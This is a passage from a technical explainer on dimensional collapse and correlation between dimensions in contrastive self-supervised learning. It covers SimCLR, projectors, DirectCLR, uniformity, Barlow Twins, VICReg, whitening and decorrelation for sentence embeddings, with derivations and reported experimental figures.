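They list SimCLR's loss as another cause of collapse, but their formula leaves the positive pair out of the denominator, while SimCLR's published formula includes it. Even with their formula, the loss would cause collapse only if the noise variance exceeded the data variance by a factor as large as the number of training inputs.

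### How stacked layers leave weak directions behind

Jing and colleagues' other explanation does not require strong augmentation. They added a second weight matrix, so that $z = W_2W_1x$. Two matrices can't represent any linear map that a single matrix can't, but the second matrix changes the path that gradient descent takes.

During training the difference $W_1W_1^{\top} - W_2^{\top}W_2$ stays constant while both matrices keep growing, so the difference matters less and less. As a result, the layers align: the direction that $W_1$ stretches most at its output becomes the direction that $W_2$ stretches most at its input, and so on down the list. Each direction then passes through the network separately. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the two layers' singular values for one direction, and $g$ is the value of $\hat\Sigma_0 - \hat\Sigma_1$ along it, then

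$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = g\,\sigma_1\sigma_2^2, \qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt} = g\,\sigma_2\sigma_1^2$$

Each singular value grows in proportion to itself and to the square of its partner. If the two are equal, their product $p = \sigma_1\sigma_2$, which is the total stretch along that direction, grows at the rate $2gp^2$. Starting from $p_0$, it reaches

$$p(t) = \frac{p_0}{1 - 2g\,p_0\,t}$$

The example below has two directions with the same data variance and $g = 1$. Both layers start with a singular value of 0.5 in the strong direction and 0.4 in the weak one, so the products start at 0.25 and 0.16.

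| Time | Strong direction | Weak direction | Ratio | Effective rank of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 1.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2.1 | 1.61 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 3.3 | 1.34 |
| 1.9 | 5.00 | 0.41 | 12.3 | 1.04 |

The only difference between the two directions is that one starts out somewhat larger. Neither shrinks, yet the output ends up close to a line. In a one-layer network with the same $g$, both directions would grow by the same factor, so the ratio would stay at 1.6 and the effective rank at 1.83.

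In the formula, the strong direction grows to infinity at time 2, which does not happen in real training. Once the strong direction has moved the negatives far apart, InfoNCE gives them almost no weight, $g$ falls towards zero, and both directions stop growing, which leaves the weak one at whatever size it has reached.

Jing and colleagues saw this lag in a simulation with two 16 × 16 matrices, where the smallest few singular values stayed well below the rest. Adding layers produced more collapsed dimensions, and a single layer produced none. The results changed little when the layers were separated by ReLU, the simple non-linear function that most image networks use.

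### What the proofs leave out

Both proofs concern linear networks trained by plain gradient descent, without momentum, weight decay or normalised outputs. They also assume that augmentation adds noise, which is not much like cropping a photograph. The alignment proof further requires that $\hat\Sigma_0 - \hat\Sigma_1$ stay positive in every direction throughout training and that no two singular values be equal. Jing and colleagues chose the starting weights of their simulation to meet the condition on singular values, and they expect random starting weights to align only in groups.

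They offer no theorem for deep non-linear networks, but they expect strong augmentation to matter there too. What counts as strong would depend on the shape of the data and on the network's capacity. A large network might learn to recognise two crops as the same object without deleting a direction, which a single matrix cannot do.

Some evidence from real networks agrees with the linear theory. Ziyin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and a vision Transformer (a network built from attention layers) with SimCLR on CIFAR-10. They then rescaled the larger and smaller halves of the last layer's singular values and recomputed the loss. As they increased augmentation, the minimum moved from a point where both halves were nonzero to one where one half was zero, and finally to one where both were zero. This experiment only describes the loss around one layer after training, so it does not show that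 the linear equations describe how the whole network got there.

The training procedure can also cause collapse by itself. A cosine loss can only change the direction of embeddings. If they all lie on one line through the origin, the pushes and pulls between them act along that line and can't turn any of them. *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) proves that the gradient of InfoNCE is zero in this state and attributes the collapse to large learning rates. If the steps are too large, repulsion overshoots and shifts the mean of the embeddings. In its experiment with a learning rate of 1, the embeddings ended up in a one-dimensional subspace. Ziyin and colleagues had already suggested large learning rates and small batches as a possible cause that their own theory doesn't cover.

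Repulsion is also weakest when embeddings crowd together, which is when an encoder most needs it. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) explain in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* that the cosine similarities of crowded embeddings all approach 1. Each of $K$ candidates then has a probability of about $1/K$, so no negative is pushed away much more strongly than the others, and the total push stays bounded instead of growing to stop the crowding. In their experiments with a small vision Transformer on STL-10, a set of 96 × 96-pixel photographs, a contrastively trained model with no explicit penalty on collapse reached 51.6% linear probe accuracy, against 55.0% for the best model with such a penalty. This argument explains why negatives cannot guarantee a full spectrum, but it doesn't predict which directions go missing.

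### Why a projector that nobody keeps is useful

All of these effects act on the vectors that enter the loss. In SimCLR those are the projector's outputs, so collapse can occur there and leave the embedding mostly intact.

Cosentino, Sengupta and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out how this happens with a linear projector. Let $h$ be the embedding of one copy of a picture and $h + v$ the embedding of the other. The projector's outputs for the two copies match only if it maps $v$ to zero. To satisfy the attractive part of the loss, the projector therefore has to remove every direction in which augmentation moves the embedding. More varied augmentation moves the embedding in more directions, so the projector's rank falls.

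A ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-100 with a projector from 512 to 128 dimensions. The weakest augmentation kept at least 90% of the picture in each crop and barely changed its colours, while the strongest kept as little as 8% and changed colours ten times as much. As augmentation became stronger, the projector's rank dropped, yet the linear probe on the encoder's output improved. The rank of the embeddings, counted with a threshold, was about 512 at the start, halfway through and at the end of training.

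Manna and colleagues compared neighbouring layers in ResNets trained without a projector on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and found that only the encoder's last layer collapsed. The layer before it had almost the same spectrum as in a network with a projector. When they added a projector, the low eigenvalues appeared in the projector's last layer. Collapse thus occurs in whichever layer feeds the loss, and without a projector the encoder's last layer acts as a makeshift projector.

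If shrunken weights in that layer were the whole problem, preventing the shrinkage should make the projector unnecessary. Manna and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty, $\lVert WW^{\top} - I\rVert^2$, that keeps the last layer's singular values near 1. They scored the embeddings with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image based on the most similar training images.

| Training of the encoder | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
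|---|---|---|
| With a projector | 86.1% | 56.3% |
| No projector | 84.5% | 52.8% |
| No projector, penalty on the last layer | 85.1% | 53.1% |
| No projector, 312 of 512 outputs fixed at zero | 83.2% | 49.4% |

The penalty recovered 0.6 of the 1.6 points of accuracy that the projector added on CIFAR-10, and 0.3 of the 3.5 points it added on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet100, the penalty raised accuracy without a projector from 45.8% to 46.8%, but applying it to every layer lowered accuracy to 44.7%. Most of the projector's benefit must come from something else, probably its ability to discard information that the embedding keeps.

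Fixing 312 outputs at zero limits the rank to at most 200, and it lowered the scores by 1.3 and 3.4 points. Imposed collapse is harmful here, though much less than losing three fifths of the dimensions might suggest.

### DirectCLR

Jing and colleagues tested their account of stacked layers by designing a replacement for the projector. If adjacent layers align, the encoder can supply any rotation a linear projector would otherwise learn, so a diagonal matrix should be enough. If the projector's matrix always tends towards low rank, it could be fixed at low rank from the start. A fixed low-rank diagonal matrix with ones and zeros on the diagonal keeps some dimensions and drops the rest.

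DirectCLR has no projector and applies InfoNCE to the first part of the 2,048-dimensional embedding. The table gives linear probe accuracy on ImageNet after 100 epochs.

| Between encoder and loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.5% |
| Trainable rotation | 52.2% |
| Trainable diagonal matrix | 60.2% |
| Trainable linear projector | 61.1% |
| Fixed low-rank matrix | 62.3% |
| DirectCLR: a fixed subset of dimensions | 62.7% |
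| Two-layer non-linear projector | 66.5% |

The rotation performs about as well as no projector, as expected, because rotating all the vectors doesn't change their cosine similarities. The diagonal matrix performs nearly as well as the full linear projector, which fits the alignment theory.

The dimensions that never reach the loss still carry information, since the probe's accuracy fell to 47.9% when it used only the trained subset instead of all 2,048 dimensions. Jing and colleagues attribute this to the residual connection in ResNet-50, which adds the input of the network's last block directly to its output. The gradient enters through a few dimensions but spreads to all the channels of the earlier layer as it passes back through the block's non-linear layers. The residual connection then carries that layer's features into the whole embedding. Choosing a new random subset for the loss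 at every step gave only 43.0%, presumably because the layers never had a fixed set of directions to align with.

The last block therefore acts as a non-linear projector in DirectCLR, and Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not fully explain why non-linear projectors prevent collapse. DirectCLR trails SimCLR with its usual projector by 3.8 points, which is a fair measure of what the linear theory misses. DirectCLR's gain over training without a projector is also smaller in the CIFAR tests by Manna and colleagues, at 0.7 and 0.4 points.

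### When losing directions lowers the loss, or helps

The explanations so far treat collapse as a side effect of training. In *Content suppresses style* (2022), Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues argued that the collapsed solution often has the lowest InfoNCE loss. They divide the hidden factors behind an input into content, which is identical in the two copies, and style, which varies between them. In a photograph, content might be the kind of animal and style might be the lighting.

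If an encoder drops style entirely, the two copies of a picture match perfectly, and content alone can still separate different pictures. Keeping style raises the loss for every difference between the copies and brings little benefit. This argument holds only if there is at least one content factor, because an encoder that dropped everything would give all inputs the same vector.

Rusak and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known true factors. A trained, collapsed encoder had a loss of 0.89, lower than the 7.71 of an encoder that recovered every factor exactly. With factors on a sphere, the losses were 8.32 and 9.07, respectively. This is compatible with Ziyin and colleagues' finding that plain InfoNCE does not collapse, because their approximation describes small weights. At small weights, content does not yet separate the negatives, and repulsion still acts on style.

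On CIFAR-10, Rusak and colleagues found that the projector's outputs collapsed much less when they were not normalised, which fits the role that Ziyin and colleagues give to normalisation. Accuracy hardly changed. A linear classifier scored 91.4% on the projector's output with or without normalisation, and on the embedding it scored 93.0% with normalisation and 92.5% without. Rusak and colleagues conjecture that the projector protects the encoder by concentrating collapse in the last few layers, and these figures suggest that collapse confined to those layers has little effect on accuracy.

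Whether discarding style information hurts depends on the later task. An encoder that ignores colour can still be good at telling cars from lorries, but it will be bad at telling ripe tomatoes from green ones. Ziyin and colleagues constructed a case with two input features and a label that depended only on the first. They gave the spreading term of InfoNCE half its usual weight, so that noise with twice the variance of the data would collapse a direction. When augmentation added noise only to the irrelevant feature, that feature collapsed and prediction improved. When the noise affected both features equally, the useful one collapsed too and prediction got worse. They conclude that collapse is neutral in itself, and that augmentation should target features the task doesn't need.

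The experiment by Cosentino and colleagues is weaker evidence that collapse is useful than it may seem. Accuracy rose as the projector lost rank, but the embedding kept nearly all of its directions. The helpful collapse occurred in the projector, which they then discarded.

### Text encoders without a projector

Text encoders usually have no projector, so training applies the loss to the same vector that a search engine later stores. This is similar to training SimCLR without a projector. If the findings of Manna and colleagues carried over to text encoders, the embedding itself would lose rank. The participation ratios of roughly 55 to 62 out of 768 estimated earlier for T5 encoders would fit that, but the encoders could also have inherited them from the pretrained language model.

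These findings may not transfer directly to text encoders. Manna and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, such as ResNet, and left Transformers, the architecture of nearly all text encoders, for future work. The explanation based on stacked layers depends on which directions start out small, and a pretrained language model starts from a spectrum that earlier training has shaped. Text pairs also differ from altered images. A question and the passage that answers it vary in length, wording and style, and their differences serve as the augmentation.

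Collapse may also do less harm to a text encoder. A linear probe tests SimCLR's embeddings on class labels that SimCLR was not trained on, whereas document retrieval ranks passages by the same cosine similarity that the loss trained. If the training pairs resemble users' searches, the lost directions are mostly ones that would have added noise to the ranking. For example, an encoder trained on questions and answers might lose the directions that distinguish formal from informal writing, which would not hurt a search for facts but would make a classifier of writing style considerably worse.

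## How does training lower the correlation between dimensions?

Contrastive training can leave part of the embedding space empty, but it can also lower the correlation between dimensions. It pushes the embeddings of different inputs apart, which spreads them over more directions and reduces correlation even though the loss has no term for it. Other methods penalise the correlations directly in the loss.

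### Spreading embeddings over a sphere

Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so scaling every embedding to length 1 doesn't change the InfoNCE loss. The scaled embeddings are points on a sphere with one axis per dimension. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, described what the loss does to these points in terms of two properties. Alignment is the closeness of positive pairs, which they measure by the average distance between the two members. Uniformity is how evenly the points cover the sphere:

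$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log\, \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[e^{-t\,\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2}\Big]$$

Here $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ are the embeddings of two independent random inputs, and $t$ is a positive constant, often 2. A pair with identical embeddings contributes 1 to the average and a distant pair contributes almost 0, so lower values mean the embeddings are spread more evenly.

Minimizing the average dot product would not be enough to spread the embeddings evenly, because that average is lowest whenever the embeddings have a mean of zero, even if half of them sit at one point and half at the opposite point. With $t = 2$, the uniformity loss is −0.69 for those two points and −1.58 for an even spread around a circle.

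Wang and Isola proved that as the number of negatives $K$ grows without limit, InfoNCE minus $\log K$ approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(u,v_0)\big] + \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_v\big[e^{\cos(u,v)/\tau}\big]\Big]$$

where $v$ is the embedding of a random input. The part with the true partner $v_0$ is lowest when positive pairs coincide. The part with $v$ is lowest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, if any encoder can achieve that. On an evenly covered sphere, all dimensions have the same variance and are uncorrelated, so an encoder that reached this ideal would have a mean absolute correlation of 0 and a participation ratio equal to its number of dimensions.

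Wang and Isola gave a small convolutional network only two outputs, so that its embeddings of CIFAR-10 images lay on a circle. They compared a network with random weights, one trained on class labels, and one trained contrastively with 256 negatives. The contrastive network spread the validation images most evenly around the circle while keeping altered copies of the same image close together.

Real encoders can't exactly reach the ideal of perfect alignment and even coverage of the sphere. If alignment is perfect, all altered copies of a picture share one vector, so a finite set of pictures gives a finite set of points, which can't cover the whole sphere. The inputs may also vary in fewer ways than the sphere has dimensions.

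### Uniformity can look good after dimensions are lost

A low uniformity loss does not guarantee that the embeddings use all their dimensions. In *Rethinking the Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that adding all-zero dimensions doesn't change the loss, because the distances between embeddings stay the same. Copying every dimension doesn't make the loss worse either, and in their plots it even improved the loss, because the copies lengthened the vectors and so increased the distances. When they set 80% of the coordinates of random vectors to zero, the loss barely changed.

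Suppose the embeddings cover $k$ directions evenly and don't vary along any others. The cosine similarities of random pairs then have mean 0 and variance $1/k$, and for $t = 2$ the uniformity loss is about $-4 + 8/k$. This approximation doesn't depend on the total number of dimensions, and $8/k$ is already small at a few hundred directions.

Fang and colleagues propose a replacement based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. They treat the embeddings as a Gaussian cloud with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and compare it with an evenly spread cloud in all $d$ dimensions:

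$$\mathcal{W}_2 = \sqrt{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + 1 + \text{tr}(\Sigma) - \tfrac{2}{\sqrt d}\,\text{tr}\big(\Sigma^{1/2}\big)}$$

The trace, $\text{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The two measures give the following values for 1,000-dimensional embeddings that cover only some directions evenly. Lower is better for both.

| Directions in use | Uniformity loss | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
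| 1,000 | −3.992 | 0 |
| 200 | −3.960 | 1.05 |
| 50 | −3.840 | 1.25 |
| 10 | −3.247 | 1.34 |
| 2 | −1.575 | 1.38 |

The uniformity loss changes sharply when embeddings crowd into very few directions, while the Wasserstein distance changes most when embeddings that fill the whole space begin to lose dimensions.

### From pairs of samples to pairs of dimensions

In *On the Duality Between Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022) derived an exact link between the similarities of inputs and the covariances of dimensions. Let $Z$ be the embedding table, with one row for each of the $N$ inputs and one column for each of the $d$ dimensions. The $N \times N$ matrix $ZZ^{\top}$ holds the dot products between rows, which are the similarities between inputs. The $d \times d$ matrix $Z^{\top}Z$ holds the dot products between columns, which are $N$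 times the covariances if every column has mean zero.

The squared entries of the two matrices have the same sum. Writing out either sum gives

$$\sum_{i,i'}\sum_{j,j'} z_{ij}\,z_{i'j}\,z_{ij'}\,z_{i'j'}$$

where $i$ and $i'$ run over the rows and $j$ and $j'$ over the columns. The diagonals contain the squared lengths of the rows and columns. Let $S$ be the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of $ZZ^{\top}$, and $D$ the same sum for $Z^{\top}Z$. Then

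$$D + \sum_{j}\lVert\text{column } j\rVert^4 = S + \sum_{i}\lVert\text{row } i\rVert^4$$

Pushing samples apart lowers $S$, and decorrelating dimensions lowers $D$. If every row has length 1, the squared entries of $Z$ add up to $N$. If the columns also have equal lengths, each has a squared length of $N/d$, and the equation becomes

$$D = S + N - \frac{N^2}{d}$$

Since $N$ and $d$ are fixed, anything that lowers $S$ lowers $D$ by the same amount. Garrido and colleagues give the constant as $N - d$ when all rows and columns have length 1. This is possible only when $N = d$, because the squared entries must add up to $N$ across the rows and $d$ across the columns.

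Here are two invented arrangements of four inputs in two dimensions.

| | Crowded | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Input 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Input 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| Input 4 | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| $S$ | 11.37 | 4 |
| $D$ | 7.37 | 0 |
| Correlation between dimensions | 0.96 | 0 |

Moving inputs 2 and 4 away from their neighbours lowers both sums by 7.37 and removes the correlation. $S$ cannot fall below 4 here, because four vectors in a plane can't all be at right angles to one another.

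The condition on the columns matters. Suppose two inputs have the same embedding, (1, 0):

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad ZZ^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Z^{\top}Z = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The squared entries add up to 4 in both matrices. The two inputs coincide, so $S$ is 2, but $D$ is 0 because one column is all zeros. Complete collapse would therefore minimize a penalty on off-diagonal covariances alone, so a working loss also has to keep every dimension varying.

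SimCLR fixes the lengths of the rows but not those of the columns. Lowering $S$ may then even out the variances of the dimensions instead of lowering their covariances, and which of these happens depends on how the axes lie. The participation ratio does not depend on the axes. For centred embeddings of length 1, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix add up to 1, and their squares add up to the mean squared entry of $ZZ^{\top}$, so

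$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{1}{\text{mean squared cosine similarity over all } N^2 \text{ pairs}}$$

The average includes each input paired with itself. The participation ratio is 1.04 for the crowded arrangement and 2 for the spread one.

InfoNCE doesn't square the similarities, so it favours opposite vectors over perpendicular ones. But more than two vectors can't all be opposite to one another. Garrido and colleagues prove that with unlimited negatives, the ideal SimCLR solution gives negative pairs an average dot product of 0 with variance $1/d$, which corresponds to a participation ratio of $d$. They also trained a version of SimCLR that uses the absolute values of the similarities. Its linear probe accuracy on ImageNet was 68.71%, against 68.61% for the ordinary version, so the preference for opposite vectors has little practical effect.

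### Barlow Twins

Some methods drop negative pairs and put the correlations into the loss. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, pass two altered copies of every picture in a batch through an encoder and a projector, then standardise each output dimension over the batch. $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between dimension $i$ for the first copies and dimension $j$ for the second copies. The loss is

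$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i\sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The sum over $C_{ii}$, the invariance term, is zero when each dimension is perfectly correlated across the two copies. The sum over $C_{ij}$, the redundancy reduction term, is zero when different dimensions are uncorrelated. Barlow Twins is named after the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who proposed in 1961 that the brain recodes sensory signals to remove redundancy.

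Both terms are necessary for good results. Zbontar and colleagues reached 71.4% linear probe accuracy on ImageNet after 300 epochs with the full loss, but only 57.3% with the invariance term alone. The invariance term rules out constant outputs, which have no defined correlation, but still lets every dimension carry the same number. The redundancy reduction term alone gave 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes, presumably because nothing trains the encoder to give two copies of a picture similar embeddings.

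The weight $\lambda$ on each off-diagonal entry is only 0.005, but the projector has 8,192 outputs, so the correlation matrix has 8,192 diagonal entries and about 67 million off-diagonal ones. Together, the off-diagonal entries still have about 41 times the weight of the diagonal ones.

Barlow Twins also kept nearly all its accuracy when the batch shrank to 256 images, while SimCLR lost about four percentage points. Zbontar and colleagues explain that InfoNCE estimates the spread of the outputs from distances between samples, which takes many samples in a high-dimensional space. Barlow Twins instead uses correlations, which summarise the spread as if it were Gaussian, so it needs fewer samples. Its accuracy kept rising as the projector's output widened, but this may not be a general property of such losses. Garrido and colleagues modified VICReg, a closely related method, and made it as robust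 to output size as SimCLR.

### VICReg

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, replaced the standardisation in Barlow Twins with a separate penalty on dimensions that vary too little. Their loss has terms for variance, invariance and covariance. For batches $Z$ and $Z'$ that hold the projector's outputs for the two copies of $n$ pictures, the terms are

$$v(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\Big(0,\ 1 - \sqrt{\text{Var}(z^j) + \epsilon}\Big)$$

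$$s(Z,Z') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z_i - z'_i\rVert^2, \qquad c(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i\neq j}\text{Cov}(Z)_{ij}^2$$

$$\ell = 25\,s(Z,Z') + 25\,\big[v(Z) + v(Z')\big] + c(Z) + c(Z')$$

Here $z^j$ is the column of values for dimension $j$. The variance term $v$ is positive whenever a dimension's standard deviation falls below 1, and zero otherwise. The invariance term $s$ pulls the two copies together. For centred columns, the covariance term $c$ equals $D$ from the previous derivation, up to constant factors.

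In the example of two coinciding inputs, $s$ and $c$ are both zero. But neither dimension varies, so with $\epsilon = 0.0001$ the variance term is 0.99 for each copy, and the total loss is 49.5. The variance term therefore penalises complete collapse, which the covariance term does not.

The term uses the standard deviation instead of the variance so that gradient descent can still push the values in a column apart when they are nearly equal. If half the values are $\delta$ and half are $-\delta$, the variance is $\delta^2$, and its slope with respect to $\delta$ shrinks to zero as the values converge. The standard deviation is $\delta$, so its slope stays at 1.

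Bardes and colleagues apply the variance and covariance terms to each batch of outputs separately, so the two copies can go through different networks, such as an image encoder and a text encoder. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) builds on the same three terms.

Both methods penalise correlations in the projector's output, but downstream tasks use the embedding. Bardes and colleagues report that decorrelating the output also decorrelates the embedding, which they call a non-trivial effect. They reason that the projector expands 2,048 numbers into 8,192 through non-linear layers, so uncorrelated outputs require the embedding's dimensions to be less dependent on one another. They do not prove this, and even removing every correlation in the output could leave the non-linear redundancy that Zollikofer and colleagues, who built on Barlow Twins, set out to measure.

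### Whitening

Whitening removes correlations by transforming the vectors themselves. It subtracts their mean and multiplies them by a matrix that makes their covariance matrix the identity, so every dimension has variance 1 and every pair of dimensions has correlation 0.

For example, suppose dimensions $a$ and $b$ have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Keep $a$ and replace $b$ with

$$b' = \frac{b - 0.9a}{\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2}} = \frac{b - 0.9a}{0.436}$$

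Subtracting $0.9a$ from $b$ removes the part that $a$ predicts. Dividing the remainder by 0.436 restores the variance to 1, but it also makes any noise in the remainder 2.3 times larger.

W-MSE whitens each batch of projector outputs during training and then pulls the two copies together. Zbontar and colleagues describe their redundancy reduction term as a soft version of this, since it encourages an identity matrix without imposing one. Exact whitening needs more samples in the batch than dimensions. Otherwise the covariance matrix has eigenvalues of zero, and no transformation can give those directions a variance of 1.

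Balestriero and colleagues place W-MSE, Barlow Twins and VICReg in one family that goes back to canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method that transforms two sets of measurements so that they agree as closely as possible. Each transformed set must have mean zero and an identity covariance matrix, which rules out both complete collapse and correlated dimensions.

### Decorrelating sentence embeddings

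Training for sentence embeddings usually starts from a pretrained language model such as BERT. SimCSE, a widely used method, fine-tunes the model with InfoNCE. It makes each positive pair by encoding the same sentence twice with different dropout, which randomly switches off some units. Researchers often test such encoders on sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. The score is 100 times the rank correlation between the ratings and the cosine similarities of the embeddings.

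*SCD* (Klein and Nabi, 2022) combined decorrelation with a form of repulsion that needs no negative sentences. It encoded each sentence twice, with dropout rates of 5% and 15% for BERT. One term of the loss pushes these two embeddings apart by minimising their cosine similarity. A projector then expands each embedding to 4,096 dimensions, and a Barlow Twins loss on the expanded embeddings pulls the two versions together and decorrelates their dimensions.

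The repulsion term and the Barlow Twins loss oppose each other, but BERT scored highest when trained with both. Its average score on five test sets was 31.4 before training, 35.7 after training with the repulsion alone, 66.5 with the Barlow Twins loss alone and 74.0 with both.

Xu, Shao and colleagues (2023) found in *SimCSE++* that adding a Barlow Twins loss to SimCSE lowered its average score on seven test sets from 76.25 to 64.05. They attribute the drop to batch size. A batch of 64 sentences gives the 768 × 768 correlation matrix a rank of at most 64, so the loss can never turn it into the identity matrix. (Both papers print a minus sign before the invariance term, evidently by mistake, since it would reward making the copies differ.)

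They tested this by adding random vectors to the batch when computing the Barlow Twins loss. With 704 extra vectors, for a total of 768, the score recovered to 76.08. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the real sentences then make up only a twelfth of the rows. The padding therefore also weakens the loss's effect on them, which would reduce the harm whatever its cause. Barlow Twins also works on images with 256 samples and 8,192 outputs, where the rank falls even further short of the number of dimensions.

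Their alternative, dimension-wise contrastive learning, applies the InfoNCE idea to the columns of the embedding table:

$$\ell_{\text{DCL}} = -\sum_{c=1}^{D}\log\frac{e^{s(c,c)}}{\sum_{d=1}^{D} e^{s(c,d)}}$$

Here $s(c,d)$ is the sum over the batch of the products of dimension $c$'s standardised values in the first copies and dimension $d$'s in the second copies, divided by a temperature of 5. The loss is low when each dimension correlates more strongly with its own copy than with the other 767 dimensions. The other correlations need not be zero, so the loss can be low with a batch of 64. If a dimension's correlation were 1 with its own copy and 0.09 with every other dimension, the fraction would be about 99%.

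Adding this loss to SimCSE raised the average score from 76.25 to 77.40. The form of the loss suggests that it mostly reduces strong correlations between dimensions and has little effect on weak ones, but we can't confirm that from sentence-similarity scores.

### Why the starting point matters

InfoNCE can lower the correlation between dimensions in one encoder and cause dimensional collapse in another because its repulsion is strong when embeddings occupy only a few directions and weak when they already cover many. For example, the uniformity loss is 1.67 lower when embeddings cover 10 directions instead of 2, but only 0.03 lower when they cover 1,000 instead of 200. Other effects, such as augmentation noise in a weak direction, can easily outweigh such a small gain.

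Before contrastive training, pretrained language models tend to give even unrelated sentences similar embeddings, because a large part of each vector is common to many sentences. The example below uses SimCSE's batch size of 64 sentences and temperature of 0.05. Without the common part, the embeddings of true partners have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and those of unrelated sentences 0.1.

| Common share of squared length | Similarity to partner | Similarity to others | InfoNCE loss |
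|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 2.62 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.021 |
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.000007 |

Reducing the common share from 90% to 50% removes 99% of the loss. After that, the gradient is so small that training does little to reduce the share further. Training therefore spreads out the embeddings but can stop long before they fill the space.

A component that is identical in all sentence embeddings does not affect correlations, because computing them subtracts the mean. But if the sentences fall into two groups on opposite sides of one dominant direction, many dimensions vary together along it. The negatives in a sentence's own group are still very similar to it, so repulsion shrinks that direction in the same way, and the correlations fall.

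Image encoders usually start from random weights, so training has no pretrained structure to undo. The contrastive loss can easily spread embeddings across two dimensions, as it did in Wang and Isola's network, but spreading them across the last hundred of several hundred dimensions lowers the loss very little. Strong augmentation and stacked layers can then leave those directions with little variance. If the network has a projector, this happens mostly there, and the encoder embeddings that Cosentino and colleagues measured kept their rank throughout training.

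Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025), in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, provide evidence that SimCLR doesn't use all the embedding space available to it. They trained a ResNet-18 with 128-dimensional outputs and plotted the spectrum for test images. In their variant, the network outputs a mean and a variance for each dimension instead of a single value, and the loss adds a penalty that pulls this distribution towards a uniform distribution over the sphere. The variant's spectrum was much flatter than SimCLR's, and on CIFAR-100 it had nearly twice as many dominant directions.

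For text, whitening a trained encoder's embeddings gives indirect evidence that fine-tuning has already reduced the crowding. Xu and colleagues report that whitening raised plain BERT's average similarity score from 56.70 to 66.28 but lowered SimCSE's from 76.25 to 69.93. Contrastive training had probably already shrunk SimCSE's dominant directions, so whitening mainly amplified weak directions that contain noise. These scores do not measure correlation between dimensions, however. Takeshita and colleagues' experiment with T5 and BERT checkpoints, covered in the discussion of truncation, bears on the correlations more directly.

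The evidence also suggests that trained text encoders still use far fewer dimensions than they have. Klein and Nabi report a uniformity loss of −3.83 for their encoder. If they used the common setting $t = 2$, embeddings spread evenly over about 47 of BERT's 768 dimensions would give this value, but so could embeddings spread unevenly over more. The earlier estimate of 55 to 62 for T5 encoders is similar, though it comes from a different measure.

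### When training uses class labels

Supervised contrastive training, or SupCon, treats all inputs with the same class label as positive pairs, so it pulls the embeddings of each class together. If alignment were perfect, every member of a class would have the same embedding. With $C$ classes, there would then be at most $C$ distinct embeddings, which span at most $C - 1$ directions after subtracting the mean. That is 9 directions for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100, however many dimensions the encoder has.

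Fine-tuning with this loss can therefore lower the rank of an encoder that used more directions beforehand. Real training doesn't reach perfect alignment, so the rank need not fall to this limit. The lost directions separate members of the same class, so a classifier for those classes doesn't need them. Jeong and colleagues measured 93.60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for SupCon and 78.42% for SimCLR. Finding a particular photograph among others of the same class would require some of the directions that SupCon tends to remove.

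## Do encoders with less correlated dimensions perform better?

Decorrelating dimensions greatly raises accuracy when training would otherwise collapse the encoder. Among encoders that already work well, correlation predicts performance poorly. In one comparison on ImageNet, the encoder with the most dependent dimensions scored highest.

Researchers have studied this question in three ways. Some add or remove a decorrelation term in the loss and compare accuracy, although the term may change more than the correlation. Others vary one setting of a single training method, such as the image size, and check whether correlation and accuracy change together. A few compare encoders trained with different methods, as someone choosing between published encoders would.

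### One encoder can have two correlations

Correlation alone can't determine performance. The rotation that removes all correlation between dimensions leaves search results unchanged, and it doesn't change what a linear probe can do either. If a probe applies weights $w$ to an embedding $x$, then the rotated weights $Qw$ give the same output on the rotated embedding $Qx$:

$$(Qw)\cdot(Qx) = w\cdot x$$

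In the earlier example of two dimensions with a correlation of 0.9, a probe that adds them up has weights (1, 1). After the rotation, the weights (1.41, 0) give the same predictions. Both sets of weights have the same length, so a penalty on that length is equal for both.

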